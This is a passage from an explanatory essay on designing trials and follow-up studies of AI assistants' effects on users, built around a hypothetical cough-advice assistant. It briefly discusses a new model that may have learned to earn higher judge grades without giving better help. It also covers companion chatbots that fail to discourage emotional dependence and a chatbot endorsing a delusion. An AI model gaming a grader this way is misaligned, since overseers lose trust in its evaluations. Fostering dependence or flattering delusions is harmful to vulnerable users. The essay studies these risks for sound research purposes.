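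They also have to define the episode, which is all the contacts and events that belong to one problem. It has to begin with something every participant does, because half of them won't get a reply from the assistant. Chen and colleagues began it when someone in either group booked an appointment online. In the cough study, the episode begins when someone opens the assistant, describes a cough and agrees to take part. It ends when the cough has been gone for a week, or after eight weeks. A second conversation or a clinic visit about the cough belongs to the episode, but a question about a sprained ankle doesn't.

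Each person should stay in one group for the whole episode. Chen and colleagues assigned appointments rather than people to groups, so a patient who came twice could use the chatbot before one visit but not the other. That does little harm when the outcome is what a doctor prescribes that day, but it would make the chatbot's effect harder to isolate if the outcome took eight weeks to appear.

### A baseline and a comparison group

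Before anyone talks to the assistant, participants report their symptoms, how worried they are, which AI tools they use and whether they already plan to see a doctor. These answers, which researchers can't collect afterwards, show whether the two groups started out alike and what kind of person drops out later. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed people up a year after a five-week study but measured problematic AI use only at the end, so it had to use an earlier measure of dependence to check whether the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

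People who already use AI every day can't provide a baseline from before they started. Zhao and colleagues instead randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, although most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The study measured the effect of stopping, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting.

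In the cough study, the comparison group reads the page of advice, and both groups can still call a doctor or do anything else. Some people in the comparison group will ask another chatbot. The researchers need to ask about this at follow-up because it shrinks the difference between the two groups. Chen and colleagues had less trouble with this because most of the hospital's patients came from rural areas and had little experience with digital tools.

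A waiting list is a simpler but weaker comparison. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students either to use a well-being app or to wait for it. The students with the app did better on several measures, but the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the benefit came from feeling supported rather than from the app's content.

Both groups also need similar reasons to stay in the study. Zhao and colleagues offered $80 for completing two weeks without AI but $5.71 for completing one day. In the two-week group, 85.9% finished the final survey of the main study, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. The estimates were similar after an adjustment for dropout, but the cough study can reduce uneven dropout from the start by paying everyone the same amount for answering.

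### Follow-up dates and outcomes

The researchers contact participants after two weeks, when most of those who intend to see a doctor will have gone, and again after eight. They check health records at six months for illnesses that take longer to detect.

Measuring outcomes on several dates is better than measuring them once, because effects can fade or appear late. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot were less distressed than the control group, but the difference was smaller after a month than after seven days. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, people who had gone without AI did not feel more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group until the last survey, two weeks after they could use it again.

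Surveying users right after the conversation is easy, but it limits what researchers can learn. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered chatbots to 5,960 adults on the Google Health App and then asked whether they felt ready to see their doctor. Users of the specially designed versions said yes more often. Only a survey after the appointment could show whether the visit went any better.

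It should be clear whether a rise in the main outcome is good or bad. In Chen and colleagues' study, patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. The result was only marginally significant, and the researchers caution that it may reflect where people sought care rather than how healthy they were. Harmful delay is a clearer outcome for the cough study than hospital visits, because an assistant that recognises pneumonia should send people to hospital.

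If the assistant persuades more people to see a doctor, doctors will find more illness in that group while illness in the other group goes undiagnosed, which can bias the comparison. The researchers therefore ask everyone the same questions at eight weeks and offer a check-up to anyone still coughing. Doctors who don't know which group a person was in then decide whether there was a harmful delay.

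Other outcomes can include needless tests, whether the cough has gone, and why people ignored advice. With 20 such measures, each tested at the 5% level, one will on average look significant by chance, so the researchers name the main outcome in advance. For advice about a marriage or a quarrel, they would replace harmful delay with an outcome such as loneliness or satisfaction with relationships, and might also invite the other person to answer.

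### Linked conversations, consent and stopping early

Outcomes alone don't show what the assistant did to produce them. Chen and colleagues used patient identifiers to link chat logs to medical records. Among patients who had access to the chatbot, the share receiving a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share having diagnostic tests rose by 2.7 percentage points from 23%. The chatbot's advice, as recorded in the logs, may explain both changes. It attached a caution to about 70% of its mentions of general medication, but recommended tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them. The researchers couldn't tell whether patients were better off, since some who went without a prescription may have needed one.

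Linking records also makes it possible to distinguish between being offered a chatbot and using it. Only 17% of visits in the chatbot group followed a conversation with the chatbot. If the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it, the whole 4.6-point fall came from that 17%, which implies a fall of about 27 points among users.

The cough study asks for separate consent to contact the person again, to study their conversations and to consult their health records. Someone can agree to the first and refuse the others. The researchers ask before they assign anyone to a group, because a good or bad experience with the assistant could otherwise affect who agrees. In Sichuan, 640 patients in the chatbot group answered a survey after their visits, compared with 789 in a control group of almost the same size. Participants can withdraw and have their data deleted. The researchers keep names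 and contact details in a separate file from the conversations and remove the names of other people whom users mention.

Finally, the study needs a rule for stopping if it is harming people. An independent committee with no stake in the product sees the results by group, while the researchers do not. Suppose the committee checks when 3,000 people in each group have finished, and 150 in the comparison group have had a harmful delay. The rule might pause recruitment if the assistant group's rate is more than two standard errors higher, which would take at least 186 cases. If the assistant made no difference, this rule would still trigger a pause about 2% of the time with one check, and more often with several. That risk is acceptable because a needless pause delays the study by some weeks, while a missed harm damages people's health. Any participant in either group who reports coughing up blood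 gets a call the same day.

### How many people the study needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates of an outcome in the two groups. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there (80% power). Suppose harmful delay happens to 5% of the comparison group and the assistant lowers that to 4%. Then

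n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700.

Some participants won't respond to the follow-up. Zhang and colleagues heard back from 37% of their Character.AI users after about a year. At that rate, researchers must recruit roughly 18,100 people per group to get 6,700 responses in each.

| What the researchers compare | Rates | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| A rubric item in transcripts | 60% and 70% | 350 conversations |
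| Harmful delay, if everyone answers | 5% and 4% | 6,700 people |
| Harmful delay, if 37% answer | 5% and 4% | 18,200 people |
| Harmful delay, if everyone answers but only 17% use the assistant | 5% and 4.83% | 250,000 people |

The last row shows why the cough study recruits people who have already opened the assistant. If it offered the assistant to everyone with a cough and only 17% used it, as in Sichuan, the one-point benefit among users would average 0.17 points across the group.

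Recruiting more people makes up the number of missing answers, but it doesn't make the people who answer representative. Suppose the assistant lowers harmful delay by one point among the 37% who reply and raises it by 0.6 points among the 63% who don't. The overall effect is about zero, but the replies would show a benefit. Money may be better spent on reminders and phone calls than on a larger sample with the same response rate.

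Outcomes measured on a scale usually need fewer people, unless the effect is small. Zhao and colleagues planned their experiment to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which in a simple comparison takes about 175 people per group. They found a difference in loneliness of 0.10, which would take about 1,570 per group to detect. They surveyed each person up to five times, which adds precision, but a result so much smaller than the one they planned for needs repeating.

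### Trials, field studies and simulated users

Alternatives to a randomised trial for studying people over time include field studies, which observe ordinary use, and simulated users. Mitchell and colleagues compared the three methods in August 2026. The last column of the table shows how their comparison applies to the cough study.

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses | Use in the cough study |
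|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Isolates the effect of a chosen feature and pairs conversations with tested questionnaires | People drop out, may act differently when they know they are observed, and usually take part for only a few weeks | Finding out whether the assistant reduces harmful delay |
| Field study | Covers real behaviour across many tasks and kinds of people | Can't separate the assistant's effect from other events, and companies hold most of the data | Learning what people with coughs ask and how often they return |
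| Simulated users | Explores dangerous situations cheaply without exposing anyone | Stories become unrealistic over long periods, repeat stereotypes and can't reveal risks absent from the model's training data | Checking what the assistant does when a user mentions blood in a third conversation |

*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) illustrates the weakness of field studies. Among people with long-term illnesses, 9.5% of active users of a mental health chatbot reported two or more urgent care visits in six months, compared with 23.3% of non-users. The chatbot may have helped, or people who were coping well may have had more energy to use it. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

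Simulated users are often easier to help than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and rated the agents more highly than people did, so agents succeeded more often with them. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulations with users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were least accurate at simulating speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

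### Thirty simulated days with an AI companion

Simulation is most tempting where experiments on people would be hardest to justify, such as testing AI companions on children. Shen, Li and colleagues tested six models with simulated users in four age groups, from 3–6 to 19–29, in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (June 2026). Each of the 432 trials covered 30 simulated days, with up to seven exchanges a day.

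One model writes the user's messages. At the end of each day, another model updates a set of numbers that stand for the user's psychological state, such as separation anxiety. If s is one of these numbers and Δs is the change the model chooses, then the next day's value is

s′ = clip(s + Δs, 0, 1),

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1, and Δs can't exceed 0.2 in either direction. The program turns the new numbers into an inner monologue, which shapes what the simulated user writes next. A judge model scores the companion's behaviour each day from 0 to 4, with 4 the safest.

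The companions scored lowest with simulated adults aged 19 to 29 (2.64) and children aged 3 to 6 (2.91). The two age groups in between both averaged about 3.17. The companions were weakest at discouraging users from treating them as authorities and from depending on them emotionally. Shen and colleagues also report that in more than half of the trials, the average safety score was lower by day 30 than on day 1. The pattern settled after about 20 days, or 140 exchanges, and they conclude that short tests overestimate safety.

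The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. If a companion were equally safe every day and its scores varied only by chance, its first-day score would be above its long-run average about half the time, so about half of all trials would end below where they began. Averaged over the six models, 47% of trials were still at or above their first-day score on day 30, and chance alone could produce a figure close to that. Comparing average scores day by day would be a better test of whether the companions got worse.

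Even a clear decline would be evidence about the companions, not about children. A simulated six-year-old's separation anxiety rises because one model outputs a higher number and another writes messages to match. Those models may have learned from stories in which a lonely child grows attached to a machine, and would then reproduce that pattern whether or not real children behave that way. A real child might get bored by the fourth day, or a parent might take the tablet away.

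The simulation is useful for finding bad replies. If a companion encourages a simulated child to keep secrets from its parents, the developer can fix that before any real child uses the companion. Shen and colleagues present their method as a way to audit products without exposing real users. To learn whether companions change children, researchers would have to observe real children, with their parents' permission and close supervision.

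### What developers can link

Developers can link the conversations on one account to each other, to stored memories and ratings, and to the model version that produced each reply. With users' consent, developers can add survey answers or health data. They still can't see a user's second account, a conversation with a rival's assistant, or a talk with a pharmacist.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users because it had "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions". It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a random sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. Most said AI had made them faster (86%) and they learned more with it (68%). People who more often handed over whole tasks reported learning at about the same rate as everyone else.

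The study links how people use Claude with how they say their work has changed, which neither transcripts nor a survey could do alone. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't establish that Claude caused any of the changes. Anthropic acknowledges that the answers don't rule out a loss of skill, since people were judging themselves. The sample excludes anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so it leaves out people who tried Claude and gave up. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. If Anthropic asked the same people the same questions again in a year, it could at least see whose expectations had come true.

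Outside researchers usually have much less to work with. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran in the spring, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Claude read the conversations and answered the teams' questions. The teams saw only descriptions of categories and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidentiality, misuse and accuracy, but the teams were free to publish unwelcome findings. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating tasks that affected others or were hard to undo.

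Such a study can describe what a very large number of people bring to an assistant, and the questions come from outsiders rather than the company. It can't follow anyone over time, because each study drew its own random sample of conversations. It is also poorly suited to counting harms. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that Claude will find a fault in an ordinary conversation if the question requires one, and that category labels tend to be exaggerated. The teams couldn't check a doubtful label against the text of the conversations. They first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations.

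The privacy protections seem to have held. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Anthropic says it would have to reassess the risks if it supported longitudinal research, because repeated facts about one person are easier to trace.

### Donated transcripts and health records

Morrin and colleagues propose starting with patients instead of products. Clinicians who suspect that a chatbot contributed to a psychiatric episode would file a brief report and invite the patient to donate the transcripts. With consent, researchers would link the transcripts to hospital admissions, medication changes, self-harm and detention under mental health law. They would store names separately from the data, collect as little as possible and work on secure computers with strict access controls.

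Health records could document serious illness even if the user never returns to the chat, which the developers' data can't do. They could also help establish the order of events. For example, a transcript might show a chatbot endorsing a delusion in March, and the health record might show that the patient had stopped taking medication in February.

A collection of patients' chat logs needs logs from similar users who stayed well for comparison, as do the logs of the 19 harmed users. Morrin and colleagues want denominators as well as anecdotes, which would mean inviting those users to donate too. Some patients will be too unwell to consent, and some will have died. The researchers also suggest supervised experiments in which volunteers could try different chatbot settings, such as more or less flattery. These would give much better evidence about causes.

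### Privacy, old models and company control

Asking users about their private lives is intrusive, and some will feel watched however careful the safeguards are, but a follow-up needn't reveal much. Most of the cough study's questions take a few minutes to answer, and the researchers can link the answers to a judge model's score without anyone reading the conversation. Participants also know they are being studied, which is often not true of people whose transcripts developers grade.

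Full conversations are much harder to share than survey answers. *RealCompanion* contains the logs of ten consenting people, with every message rewritten before release, and two of the ten account for 73% of the messages. Privacy therefore limits publishing transcripts much more than it limits asking people how they are.

A second complaint is that results arrive after the model has been replaced. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that randomised trials of medical language models had tested models with a median age of 21 months. Much of that delay is unrelated to following participants over time. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiment over about a month in June 2025, but their paper is dated July 2026. Zhao and colleagues finished their main study in July 2026 and released the results in November.

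Trials can also adapt to new models while they run. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes platform trials, which study one disease and add new treatments as they become available. A cough trial could keep one comparison group and add each new version of the assistant, as long as it compares people who joined in the same period. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues, in which developers update a model during a trial while monitoring continues.

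Some findings will stay useful after the model is replaced. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) suggests that results about people and institutions may stay informative for longer than model scores. How many people come back for a second survey, or how often they do what they said they would, probably changes more slowly than a model's accuracy. But estimating the size of the assistant's effect requires new evidence when the model changes.

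Company control is the hardest of the three problems to solve, though researchers can do a lot without a large developer's permission. Chen and colleagues worked with a hospital and a start-up. Zhao and colleagues installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services and detected whether participants had used ChatGPT on another device. But only the developer can draw a random sample of all its users or randomly change what they receive. Companies also have an interest in the results. Two of the researchers who tested the well-being app disclosed that they work for the company that makes it, and a third disclosed holding shares in it. Registering the analysis in advance and guaranteeing the right to publish reduce this problem, but outsiders still need a company to agree to the study.

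### A cheaper plan in stages

Most developers won't run a 36,400-person trial for every kind of question, but they can get much of the benefit by grading every transcript they have permission to grade and following up with only some of the users. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 health conversations a month, a judge model costs 5 cents per transcript, and each completed follow-up costs $20. Grading every transcript costs $5,000. Completing follow-ups for 2,000 conversations adds $40,000, compared with $2 million for all 100,000.

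The developer should immediately fix clear failures found by grading, such as a reply that tells someone to ignore chest pain. Meanwhile, it should invite a random sample of users to a follow-up, including people whose conversations got good grades, and compare the grades with what later happened to those users. A hypothetical month might look like this.

| Grade | Conversations | Users who answered | Harmful delay |
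|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60,000 | 1,200 | 48 (4%) |
| Middle | 30,000 | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| Low | 10,000 | 200 | 18 (9%) |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 96 (4.8%) |

The grades partly predict harmful delay, which is about twice as common after a low grade as after a high one. But half of the 96 cases of harmful delay followed conversations with high grades. The developer can ask doctors to read those 48 conversations, where users allow it, and look for something the rubric missed.

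A new model then arrives and earns better grades: 80% high, 15% middle and 5% low. If each grade still means what it did before, harmful delay should fall to

0.80 × 4% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.05 × 9% = 4.4%.

The developer checks the prediction by following up 2,000 of the new model's users, among whom it expects 88 cases (4.4%). If it finds 120 (6%), the grades have improved while the outcomes have worsened. Allowing for chance in both samples, a gap this large would occur only about two or three times in 100. The new model may have learned to get higher grades without giving better help, or its users may be sicker. Either way, the developer should stop using the old grades to predict outcomes until it has found the reason and revised the rubric or the prediction.

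In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) turn this check into a general method. They use a small set of expensive labels to learn f(S), the average outcome for a judge score S. For each new model or period, they collect a few more labels and test whether the average of Y − f(S) is zero, where Y is the actual outcome. If it isn't, they recalibrate or decline to report a figure. On 4,961 prompts, expensive labels for 5% of the data were enough to rank pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at about a fourteenth of the cost. The check also caught a deliberately unhelpful system whose replies the judge had overrated.

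The test was easier than following patients because the expensive labels came from GPT-5, a model grading text. Users' health depends on much more than the reply, and many users don't answer follow-up questions. A developer working with real outcomes will need far more labels and should expect a weaker connection between the reply and the outcome.

A link between grades and outcomes doesn't show that raising the grades would help anyone, as with hospitals' aspirin scores. Before training a model to satisfy a rubric item, such as asking about medicines, the developer can test the item in a small trial. The developer sets the stopping rule in advance, gives a random half of users a version that asks more often, and follows samples from both halves. With 2,000 answers from each half, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful delay from 5% to about 3.2%. Detecting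 a fall to 4% takes about four months of such samples. If the model is replaced during the trial, the developer can continue by making the same change for a random half of the new model's users and comparing the two halves within each model.
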